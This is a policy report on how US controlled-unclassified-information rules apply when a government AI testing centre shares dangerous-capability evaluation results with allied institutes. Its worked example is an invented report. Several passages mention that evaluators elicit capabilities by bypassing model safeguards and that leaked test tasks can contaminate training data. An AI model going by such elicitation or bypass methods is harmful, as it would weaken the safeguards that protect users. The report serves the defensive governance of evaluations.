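# Dissemination controls for sharing sensitive AI evaluation results with foreign governments

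## What evaluation results contain and who wants to share them

A dissemination control is a rule on who may receive a piece of information. Governments have long attached such rules, usually as a short label on the page, to military plans, police files and trade secrets that companies hand over. In recent years they have also acquired sensitive findings from state institutes that test artificial intelligence models for dangerous abilities. Some of those findings are too risky to publish but bear on the safety of allied countries whose citizens use the same models. The American rules on sharing such findings with other countries are older than the institutes and were not written with AI models in mind.

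### Dangerous-capability evaluations and the institutes that run them

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early statement of the idea, distinguishes these tests from alignment evaluations, which measure what a model is inclined to do. Its list of nine dangerous capabilities includes cyber-offence (finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them), weapons acquisition, deception, manipulation and a model's capacity to spread copies of itself.

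Testers measure these things in several ways, and each leaves a different kind of record. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes four. In automated tests, a model answers many questions, and a second model scores the answers against marking schemes written by experts. Agent tests give the model software tools and a long task, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system, and record every step in a transcript. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand and write down what they find. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only internet search. The institute also works on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, that should trigger some action when a model reaches them. An evaluation result can therefore be a score, a judgement, a test task,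 a method, a transcript or a report that combines them.

Developers and private firms test AI models, but government testers can add what their security services know about threats. The American government tester is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This report calls it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name under which it signed its current agreements with developers. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from the name in June 2025, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In late September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI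 to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, and by mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

CAISI depends on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that CAISI had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers were supplying versions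 with weakened safeguards so that testers could see what the safeguards would normally block. It also reported that the new agreements allow testing in classified environments. CAISI's published remit, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page, is to lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and chemical weapons. CAISI can therefore produce both classified and unclassified results. It stopped publishing its research in 2026, so allies can learn its findings only through a private channel.

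The most obvious recipient is UK AISI, the British government's testing body, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 and has had a memorandum on joint work with the American institute since 2024. A wider group of possible recipients is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They set up the Network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

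Membership in the Network is a poor guide to how far Washington trusts a member with secrets. Besides the United States, the Network has nine members: eight states with very different security ties to Washington, and the European Union, whose 27 member states include France, which also has its own seat. An official willing to send a result to London may not be willing to send it to Nairobi or Brussels. But the members do want to work on live models together. The Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* briefing note records that Canada's institute is taking part in joint model evaluation exercises. Partners in a joint test will expect to see the results. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposed that the two institutes share some categories of information with the Network, withhold others and judge the rest case by case.

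### A report in five portions

Suppose that CAISI tests an American developer's unreleased model and writes up what it found. The report is invented, but real testing can produce every kind of material in it. It has five portions:

- (A) a headline score for cyber-offence, with a judgement that the model has passed a capability threshold;
- (B) the test tasks, and the prompting methods that drew the capability out;
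- (C) transcripts in which the model finds and uses an unpatched flaw in another company's software;
- (D) details of the unreleased model itself;
- (E) the model's answers to questions about nuclear weapons.

Portion A is a few lines long and warns an allied government that a model due for public release can do something earlier models could not. It may be the only part that matters to a minister, but testers abroad will find it harder to use. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a July 2026 guide written for the Network's series on best practice, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval around that score runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model with 87 correct answers may be no better. An ally that receives the score without the interval, the method and the model's settings cannot safely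 compare it with its own results.

Even a bare score can do harm. Shevlane and colleagues recalled a remark that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible, and they feared that proof of a new offensive capability would draw money into weapons programmes. They also feared that, because scores on dangerous tasks tend to rise with a model's general ability, a rival developer that sees them may learn that it is behind and cut corners on safety to catch up. For reports between developers, they suggested disclosing only that a model had passed a threshold, setting the thresholds high, and withholding the rest until release. The worry has less force for models already on the market. UK AISI has published results for four large language models, and CAISI released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The worry still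 applies to the invented report because its model is unreleased.

Portion B has the most scientific value for an allied institute. With the tasks and prompts, its staff can rerun the test, check the American score and test domestic models on the same problems. They need the prompts as much as the tasks, because a model often does not show its full ability under default settings. Testers have to draw that ability out, which is called capability elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that without elicitation, testers can badly misjudge what a model can do. Elicitation may involve improving the prompts, training the model further on similar tasks, building supporting software around it, or bypassing the developer's safeguards.

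An attacker could use all of that on a similar model. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that others could train a model on the test tasks and so teach it the skill being tested. They advised the most caution with elicitation methods that had taken creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to find. Portion B can also lose its value without an attacker. If the tasks reach the open web, whether through a thief or an allied official acting in good faith, developers may collect them as training data, and the next generation of models will have trained on the test. The Canadian institute thinks that evaluators can cut this risk substantially only by holding back a large share of their test sets.

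The transcripts in portion C matter to people who had no part in the evaluation. An ally that runs the flawed product could protect its networks while the manufacturer prepares a fix, a practical benefit that no score can provide. Its testers could also see the steps the model took. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that a correct final answer can hide a huge mistake along the way, which only the full record of steps will show. If the transcripts leak, however, anyone who can follow them can break into the same product until its maker issues a fix and its users install it.

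Neither the manufacturer nor its customers signed an agreement with CAISI. They also do not fit easily into the Canadian guide's three audiences: the public, trusted actors such as governments and evaluation networks, and the developers or owners of the AI system under test. Portion C also stays sensitive for less time than the other portions. Most of the danger passes once the repair is widely in place, so a restriction that was right in March may no longer be needed by June.

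Some of portion D has to be shared with portion A so that readers can interpret the score. The Canadian guide lists the model's version and settings among the facts that a reader of any result needs. Advance knowledge of the model would also give an allied institute time to ask the developer for its own access. A leak would show competitors a product before launch, and Shevlane and colleagues expected some of them to respond by rushing their own releases and spending less time on safety.

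CAISI would probably be harmed more. If a developer's plans leak through a foreign ministry, the developer can refuse to supply its next model, or supply it later and with less detail, and both the American government and its allies would then know less. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that the model's owner and the outside evaluator each hold information that the other should not see, and that existing arrangements protect the evaluator's information less well. On that view, CAISI needs to keep portion B from developers, who might train on it, and portion D from the developer's rivals.

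The case for sending portion E is the weakest of the five. Allied governments have good reason to ask whether a model makes a nuclear weapon easier to obtain, but a short judgement with a stated level of confidence answers most of that question, and is closer to A than to E. Only specialists who already know the right answers can do much with the model's own words, and few governments employ such specialists; among the other states in the Network, only Britain and France have nuclear weapons. A leak would spread any correct answers, and where right and wrong were mixed, the testers' grades would show readers which parts to believe. The Canadian institute holds that evaluators cannot safely publish test sets on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and would allow sharing them only in limited contexts, after careful vetting, with recipients who have a legitimate need for them.

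Shevlane and colleagues addressed their cautions chiefly to developers, researchers and auditors, and said little about one government passing results to another. Three years later, the Canadian institute said explicitly that evaluators could securely send even the methods for defeating a model's safeguards to institutions such as the Network's members. It asked for "appropriate controls" on the transfer but left each government to work out what those are.

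### Classification, markings and approvals

The United States divides information into classified and unclassified. An authorized official who finds that disclosing information could damage national security classifies it as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Everything else is unclassified, but other laws protect much of it, including trade secrets, from disclosure.

A marking is a label that shows how a document should be handled. The Network's best-practice document is marked "OFFICIAL", which in British government usage is the lowest of three classifications, and anyone may download it. A reader who knew only the American system could not tell from the word whether access to the document should be restricted.

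A classification level indicates how much harm disclosure would do, while a dissemination control specifies who may receive the information. The two can vary separately, so a label can mark a Secret paper as open to several allies or an unclassified paper as closed to all foreigners.

A government can decide which results an ally may receive in two ways. Under per-item approval, an official examines each document or result before it leaves and rules on that release alone. Under a standing authorization, the government decides in advance that a defined class of information may go to named recipients, and staff then send whatever falls within the class. With per-item approval, the label records a decision that an official has already made about that document, whereas with a standing authorization, the person who applies the label in effect makes the decision by placing the document in a class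 that someone else has already cleared.

The second method is attractive because it is fast. UK AISI estimates that its lightest tests take one to two weeks from start to finished report, and it works to tight timelines before a model's release. If a review runs past the release date, the warning arrives after the public has the model. Sharing forty reports with nine other Network members would also require 360 rulings, or 1,800 if each report had five portions that needed separate treatment, from a government whose testing centre runs on $10 million a year. However, nobody foresaw the dangerous fact in portion C when the test began, so no class drawn up in advance could have described it. An official who read the transcripts might catch it, so it is unclear whether a label can replace that official's decision.

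## Which results can be marked as controlled unclassified information

CAISI is responsible for unclassified testing, so its staff would first consider marking the invented report as controlled unclassified information (CUI). CUI is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits federal agencies to protect. Officials may not apply the label just because the information seems dangerous.

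### One system in place of a hundred markings

Until 2010 each agency protected sensitive unclassified papers in its own way, and together they used more than 100 markings, such as "For Official Use Only" and "Sensitive But Unclassified". According to the Department of Commerce's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) Guidelines* (2019), the public often could not see the policies behind these markings, which protected information poorly and obstructed authorized sharing. Executive Order 13556 of November 2010 replaced them with a single programme. The National Archives runs it through its Information Security Oversight Office, which wrote the detailed rule, *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), in the Code of Federal Regulations at 32 CFR Part 2002.

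The order and the rule were both still in force in mid-2026. The government's online edition of the Code included the full rule on 8 June. The Department of Commerce, which includes CAISI, also treats both as binding in its March staff course, *Basic CUI User Awareness Training* (2026).

Under the rule, agencies may restrict unclassified information only with markings from the CUI Registry, a public online list that the Archives maintains. So CAISI could not invent a label such as "AI-SENSITIVE". It could not agree on one with UK AISI either, because the rule forbids agencies to set up a parallel system in their agreements with foreign governments. Any older marking still on a page is void.

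### The entry test

Information can be CUI only if the government creates or possesses it, or if someone else does so on the government's behalf. CAISI's report clearly meets this requirement, as do the transcripts on its servers and any test tasks that a contractor writes to order. Information that outside bodies generate for themselves does not, as the Information Security Oversight Office (2016) explained when it published the rule. If a developer runs its own cyber tests and keeps the results, they are therefore not CUI, even if they are alarming. If the developer gives CAISI a copy, that copy can become CUI, but the developer's original does not.

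It is harder to decide what counts as CUI when CAISI runs tests on a developer's own computers, because the developer's logs will contain both CAISI's tasks and the model's answers. The exclusion for privately held information covers only information that did not come from an agency and was not made for one. Portion B came from CAISI, so it could remain controlled inside the developer's logs. The developer's own design details, which are the source of portion D, would not be CUI there.

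A law, regulation or government-wide policy must also either require agencies to control the information or specifically permit them to. Under section 2002.4(nn) of the Code of Federal Regulations, the permission can be indirect, such as a provision that an agency "may" release the information or one that exempts it from some disclosure requirement. An agency's general authority to make decisions and assess risks is not enough, whatever its source. A conclusion by CAISI's director that a score would help an attacker therefore does not make the score CUI. A promise of confidentiality in CAISI's agreement with a developer does not do so either, since a voluntary agreement is not a law, regulation or government-wide policy.

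CAISI also cannot rely on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records but exempts some of them, because agencies are not allowed to cite the Act as their authority for controlling information. Nor can an agency refuse a request for a page because it is marked CUI. The agency must decide from the page's content whether one of the Act's exemptions applies.

Finally, the information must fall within a category that the oversight office has approved and published in the registry. The National Archives lists more than 120, including ones for ammonium nitrate, railway safety analyses and surveys of pesticide producers, but none for AI models or tests of them. The change log of its *CUI Registry*, whose latest entry dates from September 2022, records no AI category either. CAISI would have to fit its results into categories written for other subjects.

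### Fitting the portions to existing categories

The table lists the six closest categories, as described in the National Archives' *CUI Category* pages and, for export controls, the Department of Defense's *Export Controlled* page.

| Category | What it covers | Legal basis | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| General proprietary business information | A company's products, trade secrets, research and future designs | Several authorities, depending on the information | D, perhaps A |
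| Information systems vulnerability information | Information that could harm information systems if left unprotected | 44 USC 3554 and 3555(f) | C, perhaps part of B |
| Export controlled | Technology, software and other items whose export could harm national security or non-proliferation | A long list, including 15 CFR 774 and 22 CFR Part 120 | B, if an export rule covers it |
| Export controlled research | Systematic investigation and study | 15 CFR 734.8(b) | B, if an export rule covers it |
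| Controlled technical information | Technical information with a military or space application | 48 CFR 252.204-7012 | Probably none |
| International agreement information | Information from, or produced with, a foreign government | 10 USC 130c | Joint test results, but not for Commerce |

Portion D fits easily into the proprietary category, which includes trade secrets, product research and "existing and future product designs and performance specifications". The last of these describes an unreleased model well. The Department of Defense's *General Proprietary Business Information* page adds confidential business information as an example. CAISI would still have to identify the law that protects the details. The obvious candidate is the Trade Secrets Act (18 USC 1905), which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority.

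The vulnerability category fits portion C, but not as securely as its description suggests. The National Archives describes it as covering information that could have "adverse effects" on information systems if not protected, and a working attack on an unpatched product plainly could. But the two provisions behind the category belong to the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which is mainly about the security of the government's own systems. Portion C therefore has a sound basis if federal agencies run the flawed product. If only private hospitals or foreign banks run it, CAISI would be relying more on the category's description than on the law. The registry's separate category for general critical infrastructure information might help if the product controls something like a power station.

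CAISI wrote the tasks and prompts in portion B, so they mostly contain no company secrets. Some might still count as vulnerability information, because a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is a way to attack an information system, and the registry defines such systems broadly enough to include a deployed model. This argument is stronger for a model that federal agencies already use than for an unreleased one. It doesn't apply to ordinary exam questions, even though a model might train on them.

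What the export category covers depends on the export rules listed as its authorities, though it sounds wide enough for the rest of portion B. If none of those rules covers a prompting method, CAISI cannot use the category just because sending the method abroad would be unwise. The research category has the same limit because the National Archives bases it on a single paragraph of the export regulations. The controlled technical information category fits even less well, even for a cyber-offence test that may have a military application. The National Archives bases that category on a clause in Defense Department contracts, whereas CAISI tests commercial models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

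Portion A may not qualify. A score and a sentence about a threshold reveal neither a software flaw nor a test task. The best argument for marking them is that they describe the performance of a company's future product, which would put them in the proprietary category with portion D. However, CAISI produced the score, and the developer may not have known it. A law that protects commercial secrets is also an awkward basis for a control meant to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading. If the developer published the score in its launch announcement, the commercial basis would no longer apply, even if CAISI still thought the score harmful.

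CAISI could not close that gap by stamping portion A "Draft" or "Deliberative". The Code of Federal Regulations allows agencies to use such words to show that a document is unfinished, but not to restrict who receives it. If no category fits, portion A is "uncontrolled unclassified information". CAISI could leave it off its website, but could not add the CUI labels that bar or permit release to foreigners. The CUI rule would not stop CAISI from sending the score to London, but the score would carry no CUI label to show British officials that they should not share it. If U.S. officials found that unacceptable, they would have to ask whether the score met the separate test for classification.

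CAISI may be unable to use the international agreement category for results it receives from UK AISI or produces with it, even though the category seems to fit. The National Archives names only three officials who may decide that information needs this protection: the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for Coast Guard matters. The Secretary of Commerce is not among them. Unless a result falls within the national security programmes of another department that took part in the test, such as Energy, CAISI would have to find a different category for it, and there might be none that covers a British score for a British model.

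### Writing the label

CUI is either Basic or Specified. It is Basic if the underlying law requires or allows protection but sets no specific handling rules, in which case the programme's standard rules apply. It is Specified if the law sets its own handling rules, with the standard rules filling any gaps. Commerce warns staff in its training that Specified is not a "higher level". Its rules may be stricter than the standard ones or simply different. The vulnerability category is always Basic and controlled technical information is always Specified, while proprietary information can be either, depending on the law that protects it.

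The label appears as a banner at the top of each page containing CUI. It has up to three parts, separated by double slashes: the letters "CUI", the category, and any limit on who may receive the information, such as NOFORN, which bars foreign release. According to a marking class by the Information Security Oversight Office (2021), CUI Basic needs only the first part. The Department of Commerce tells its staff to add the category for both CUI Basic and CUI Specified, as the rule allows. A CAISI page about portion C would therefore read "CUI//ISVI", while another agency might write only "CUI".

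The first page must also identify the designating agency, which is the agency that decided the information was CUI. For the invented report, that is Commerce, so a reader who doubts the label knows to ask Commerce about it.

The banner has to cover all the CUI in the document and be the same on every page that contains any. If portion D were CUI Specified, a report containing C and D would carry "CUI//SP-PROPIN/ISVI" on all of those pages, even one where the only controlled sentence concerned the software flaw. Someone given only that page could not tell which part of the banner applied to which sentence.

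Portion marking solves this by putting a short label at the start of each section or paragraph. The Code of Federal Regulations encourages it but requires it only when a document contains both CUI and classified information, as would happen if portion E proved to be classified. Commerce leaves it optional, but staff who mark one paragraph must mark them all, including uncontrolled ones. The effort would be worthwhile for CAISI because an official could see at once that portion A was uncontrolled and send it without C or D, instead of holding back the whole report because of its banner.

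### Thousands of transcripts

Agent tests can produce thousands of transcripts, too many to label by hand. Under section 2002.20(a)(8), when the quantity or nature of the information makes individual marking impractical, staff may alert recipients in another obvious way, such as a login notice, a user access agreement or a sign on a storage container. CAISI could keep the transcripts on a server and show the login notice to every authorized reader, including any from an allied institute.

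The rule generally requires agencies to mark all CUI before sending it elsewhere, unless the oversight office specifically permits otherwise. An agency's senior CUI official can waive marking for documents that stay inside the agency, but the waiver ends when the documents leave. The safest course would be for software to mark each file when someone downloads it from the server.

A shared login notice saves people from labelling each file, but it does not settle which files are CUI. In most of the transcripts, the model may try a few commands and give up, revealing nothing about anyone's software. The Department of Commerce warns that marking information that does not qualify can count as misuse of CUI. Someone must still find the transcripts that contain the flaw, or write a filter to find them and check that it works.

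### Marks that hide mistakes

Agencies may not use the label to conceal illegality, negligence or ineptitude, or to prevent embarrassment to a person, an agency or one of the government's partners. Suppose an error by CAISI's staff had let the model in portion C attack a real company's network instead of a practice one. CAISI could mark the technical details of the flaw, but not its account of the error merely to hide the error. A developer's dismay at a high score for cyber-offence would also not justify controlling portion A.

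This rule depends on motive, which is hard to prove when a page contains both a real vulnerability and an awkward fact. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, people who lawfully hold the information can challenge the label, anonymously if they wish, and the agency must reply and protect them from retaliation. If the parties cannot settle the dispute, it can go to the oversight office and, on appeal, to the President. Everyone must follow the label in the meantime, so even a successful challenge might come too late for an ally preparing for a model's release.

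### When control ends

Agencies should remove controls, which the rule calls decontrolling, as soon as the information no longer needs them. Where feasible, they must also mark the document from the start with a date or event that ends the controls. After that date or event, holders can treat the information as decontrolled without asking anyone, unless the governing law requires consultation first. The event must be foreseeable, and any authorized holder must be able to verify it without special access or knowledge.

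A model's public release is a natural event for ending control of portion D, since an official in London can see that the product is on sale. CAISI would have to define "release" carefully, because developers sometimes give a model to selected customers first. They may also cancel a launch, in which case control would continue indefinitely. After a launch, the model's name and abilities may be public while its training methods remain secret and valuable to a rival, so CAISI would do better to split portion D and attach the release event only to the part that the launch will reveal.

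The manufacturer's publication of a repair is easy to verify, but it comes too early to end the control on portion C, because customers still have to install the repair. Nobody outside the manufacturer can easily tell when most of them have done so. A fixed date some weeks after the expected repair would be less precise but easier to apply, and CAISI could lift the control sooner if customers installed the repair quickly. Portion B would also need a date, probably a distant one, because its tasks stay useful for as long as testers keep using them and outsiders cannot see when CAISI retires a task.

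Decontrol ends the special handling rules but does not authorize publication. The agency must make a separate decision under its ordinary procedures before any public release. Leaked information stays controlled, so if portion B appeared on a public website, CAISI's staff would still have to treat their own copy as CUI. The rule also bars agencies from decontrolling information to cover up a leak.

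### What a new category would require

A category for AI evaluation results would remove much of this improvisation, but CAISI cannot get one just by requesting it. A legal authority must first protect the information, as GSA (2024), the federal property and purchasing agency, reminds its own staff. An internal CAISI policy would not be enough. Congress could pass a statute, Commerce could issue a regulation if it has the power, or the White House could adopt a government-wide policy. Commerce's chief information officer, who is its senior CUI official, would then submit the authority to the National Archives, where the oversight office would decide whether to add the category to the registry.

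The Archives has sometimes approved categories before a permanent authority was in place. In September 2018 it added nine provisional categories, most of them on homeland security subjects. One, operations security information, covers unclassified signs of the government's "intentions, capabilities, operations, or activities", and the Archives lists only a provisional approval of 7 September 2018 as its authority. Another includes information about "developing or current technology", but the Archives ties it to harm to the objectives of the Department of Homeland Security, so CAISI could not use it as it stands. These approvals suggest that the Archives could approve an AI category quickly if it wished to. All nine are still on the list, so a provisional category can last for years.

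The wording of the authority would matter more than the category's name. If the authority only permitted agencies to protect AI test results, the category would be Basic. Portions A and B would then be controlled, but the ordinary rules would govern their release abroad. A more detailed authority could make the category Specified and set out which kinds of result may go to which allied institutes, and on what conditions.

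## The lawful government purpose test applied to a foreign institute

Once CAISI's staff have marked a portion as CUI, they may send it to UK AISI only if the transfer serves a "lawful government purpose". The CUI rule's definition of that phrase was written with American bodies in mind, and a British institute's work may not fit it.

### Four conditions for access

Section 2002.16(a)(1) of the Code of Federal Regulations sets four conditions for sharing CUI:

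- the sharing complies with the law, regulation or policy behind the CUI category;
- it furthers a lawful government purpose;
- no authorized limited dissemination control, such as NOFORN, restricts it;
- no other law prohibits it.

When all four conditions hold, agencies "should" share. Under the rule, holders of CUI Basic should also "encourage" access for any recipient who meets the conditions. The same applies to CUI Specified unless the law governing that information restricts sharing. A CAISI official with only a general unease about sending a result therefore has no good ground to withhold it. But UK AISI could not compel the official to share it, because the rule creates no right enforceable in court against the US government.

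Classified information, by contrast, is withheld unless the reader has a security clearance and the holder decides that the reader needs that particular information for an authorized government task (the "need-to-know" test). CUI requires no clearance, and sharing it only has to further a lawful government purpose, which is a looser standard than need. UK AISI could probably judge the threshold finding in portion A without seeing every prompt in portion B. That would count against sending the prompts under need-to-know, but under the CUI rule it is enough that they would help.

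Some unclassified categories are still subject to the stricter test. For example, according to the regulation as CustomsMobile reproduces it, staff share the Defense Department's unclassified controlled nuclear information on a need-to-know basis, and any release to NATO or a foreign body requires prior review and approval. The general presumption in favour of sharing cannot override such requirements, because sharing must comply with the category's own law.

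The presumption may also be weaker in practice than on paper. In a September 2026 notice on running the CUI programme, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026) cited foreign intelligence collection among its reasons for consistent protection, alongside the aim of efficient sharing. An official who reads the notice may hesitate to send a file abroad, even to a close ally.

### Whose purpose counts

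The rule defines a lawful government purpose as any "activity, mission, function, operation, or endeavor" that the US government "authorizes or recognizes" as within its own legal authorities or those of "non-executive branch entities". The definition's example of such entities is state and local law enforcement, so a county police force can receive CUI for its own investigations.

A foreign institute cannot rely on the same words, because the rule's definition of a non-executive branch entity expressly excludes foreign entities. That definition includes Congress, the courts, state, tribal and local governments, and private organizations. The rule defines foreign entities separately, to include foreign governments, international organizations of governments, and foreign companies and charities. UK AISI, the European Union and a British AI developer are all foreign entities.

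On a narrow reading of the test, UK AISI's own mission is not a lawful government purpose, because Britain's legal authorities are neither those of the US government nor those of a non-executive branch entity. The purpose would have to come from US law. CAISI could still send the result, but it would have to explain which US activity the transfer served.

A broader reading would let the British mission count if the US government recognized it as legitimate. The best support for this reading is section 2002.16(c)(1), under which a holder may send CUI only if they reasonably expect all intended recipients to have a lawful government purpose for receiving it. Applying that condition to foreign recipients would be odd if only American missions counted. The rule also plainly allows for some CUI to go abroad, since it specifies what agencies should encourage when they make agreements with foreign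 entities. The drafters may have excluded foreign entities from the other definition for an unrelated reason. Agreements with non-executive branch entities must require them to follow the CUI rule, and the US government could hardly impose that term on another state.

The narrow reading fits the wording better. The government must recognize the activity *as within* one of two sets of legal authorities, and its recognition does not create a third. This reading still allows foreign sharing, because a British tester in a joint evaluation has an American purpose for receiving the results, namely the evaluation itself. The two readings lead to different outcomes when only the recipient benefits. If Kenya's government wanted portion C to protect Kenyan hospitals, that aim might be enough on the broad reading, but on the narrow one CAISI would have to show how protecting them served an activity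 within American authority.

The Pentagon tends to look for the lawful government purpose in the US government's own activity. The Department of Defense (2022) considered whether its staff could show CUI to outsiders whom federal agencies must consult under the National Historic Preservation Act. It concluded that the consultation was itself a lawful government purpose, so staff could share the CUI it required, whatever the outsiders' own legal powers. The department also read its internal instruction as allowing holders to share CUI either with people who have a lawful government purpose or to further one. A foreign institute could qualify on the second ground.

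The Department of Defense has also accepted foreign governments as recipients of CUI. *What's New*, the change log for its CUI website, records a July 2023 memorandum to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. The memorandum allowed holders to share CUI with representatives of foreign governments, and the department noted that the policy covered all foreign governments, not only Canada's. A further memorandum, posted in February 2024, tied such sharing to "official business for DoD and the U.S. Government". Neither summary explains how a foreign government's mission fits the definition of a lawful government purpose, and Commerce does not have to follow the Defense Department's view.

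CAISI thus needs to identify an American activity that the exchange serves. Its published remit is to lead unclassified evaluations, so an exchange that improves those evaluations qualifies. For example, if British testers rerun portion B and get a different score, CAISI learns something about its own test. The remit is a weaker basis for sharing a warning that benefits only Britain, and CAISI would want authority to cooperate with allies in that case.

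The 2024 memorandum on joint work with the British institute and American membership in the Network are evidence that the government recognizes such cooperation. But neither is a statute, and CAISI has been renamed twice since the memorandum was signed. A careful official would check that the memorandum is still in force and that it covers test results as well as methods. An express instruction to exchange results with allied institutes would remove most of the doubt. A mandate to represent American interests abroad would help less, since an official could just as easily cite it to justify withholding a score that a foreign regulator might use.

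### Who decides, and on what evidence

The authorized holder, meaning the person or body that has the CUI and may lawfully handle it, decides whether sharing it with a foreign institute serves a lawful government purpose. At CAISI, that could be an evaluator working with the transcripts. The CUI rule does not require a foreign disclosure specialist to approve the decision, though another law or Commerce's own policy might.

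The holder needs a reasonable expectation that the test is met, not proof. The rule does not list acceptable evidence, but the obvious place to start would be a written request naming the result that UK AISI wants, the people who will read it and what they will do with it. A joint test plan would be better evidence, because CAISI would have agreed to the purpose before anyone knew the score. The holder could also check the request against the institute's published functions. A team that runs cyber evaluations has an evident reason to request portion B, but a trade ministry would need to explain its request.

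The expectation must cover "all intended recipients". Emailing one British evaluator requires one judgement, but using a shared folder open to a whole department requires a judgement about everyone with access, or at least about the department's reasons for giving them access. The rule does not specify whether CAISI could make that judgement once for an entire institute, but nothing in its wording prevents a standing finding that UK AISI's cyber team has a lawful purpose for receiving cyber results, as long as the finding is still reasonable when each result is sent.

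When CUI goes to a non-executive branch entity, the sender must also expect the recipients to know the basics of handling it. That term excludes foreign entities, so the rule as written applies this requirement to a sheriff's office in Ohio but not to a ministry in Paris. CAISI would be wise to apply it to foreign recipients anyway.

A label cannot supply any of this evidence. The marking "CUI//ISVI" at the top of portion C identifies the kind of information on the page, but not why someone in London wants it.

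### When the recipient finds another use

Suppose UK AISI asks for portion C to study how the model found the software flaw, and a British intelligence agency then uses the flaw to break into a foreign network. CAISI's evaluator probably did nothing wrong. The test is what the holder reasonably expected before sending, and a later change of plan abroad does not make that expectation unreasonable. The evaluator's position is weaker if the stated purpose was false from the start, because the rule's definition of unauthorized disclosure includes unintentional disclosure without a lawful purpose and makes no exception for a holder whom the recipient deceived.

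The rule is harder to enforce against the British side. It defines misuse as use by "someone" contrary to CUI policy, which is broad enough to cover what the agency did. But the rule is an instruction to American agencies. It binds outsiders, even domestic ones, only through agreements, and agencies are asked only to "encourage" foreign entities to protect the information. Without a binding promise from the British government, CAISI's main remedy would be to stop sending results, since it could no longer reasonably expect the institute to keep to its stated purpose. For classified information, by contrast, governments have bilateral security agreements that limit how each side may use the other's information, according to a regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile.

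Regulation is a harder case than espionage because it may not change the purpose for which the result was shared. If UK AISI received portion A to assess the danger to the British public, and ministers then restricted the model, they acted on the assessment that the score was meant to inform. American officials who dislike foreign rules for American products might still say they never approved that use. The request should therefore state whether the institute may pass the result to a regulator, because each government could interpret "safety research" in its own favor.

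Passing portion D to a British developer would be a clearer breach, because the developer would gain a competitor's plans and it is hard to name an American activity that this would further. Portion B is less clear. If UK AISI used the prompts to test a British company's model and then explained the weaknesses to the company, the company would benefit, but so would the model's later users, including Americans. Giving the company the prompts as training data would spoil the test for CAISI as well.

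### The Air Force and release "without further coordination"

The American armed forces have already tried letting ordinary staff apply the purpose test to foreigners. They started with a strict rule, Department of Defense Instruction 5200.48 of March 2020, which allows CUI to go to a foreign recipient for official defence business only if a disclosure authority has approved the release and the document is marked as releasable to that recipient. The Air Force added its own requirements.

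Some in the military thought CUI procedures were hindering alliances. An article from ALSSA, which writes guidance for all the American services, warned that poor implementation could obstruct disclosure and damage partners' trust. On 31 January 2024, the Under Secretary of Defense responsible for the policy dropped the requirement for a foreign disclosure decision. The Department of the Air Force (2024) added the change to its own rules that November, letting staff share CUI with a foreign recipient "without further coordination".

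| | DoD Instruction 5200.48 (2020) | Air Force additions before November 2024 | Air Force memorandum, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | By a disclosure authority | Decision coordinated through the local foreign disclosure office | None, unless a law or policy requires it |
| Marking | Must show release to the recipient | No change | Must not be NOFORN |
| Signed agreement | Not a condition of the foreign-release paragraph | Disclosure agreement or country-to-country agreement | Air Force requirement removed |

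The 2020 instruction did not allow staff to share a document abroad if it had no release marking. The memorandum changed this, allowing staff to share such a document if the recipient had a lawful government purpose and the transfer complied with applicable laws and policies. Staff could still consult lawyers or disclosure officers, but did not have to.

The last proviso was a substantial restriction. The Air Force listed five kinds of CUI whose governing laws and policies still required review and approval before foreign release: controlled technical information, export-controlled information, personal information under the Privacy Act, proprietary business information and NATO information. It called these examples, so other categories may need approval too. Proprietary and export-controlled information are among the most likely categories for an AI evaluation report. System vulnerability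 information, the natural category for portion C, is not on the list.

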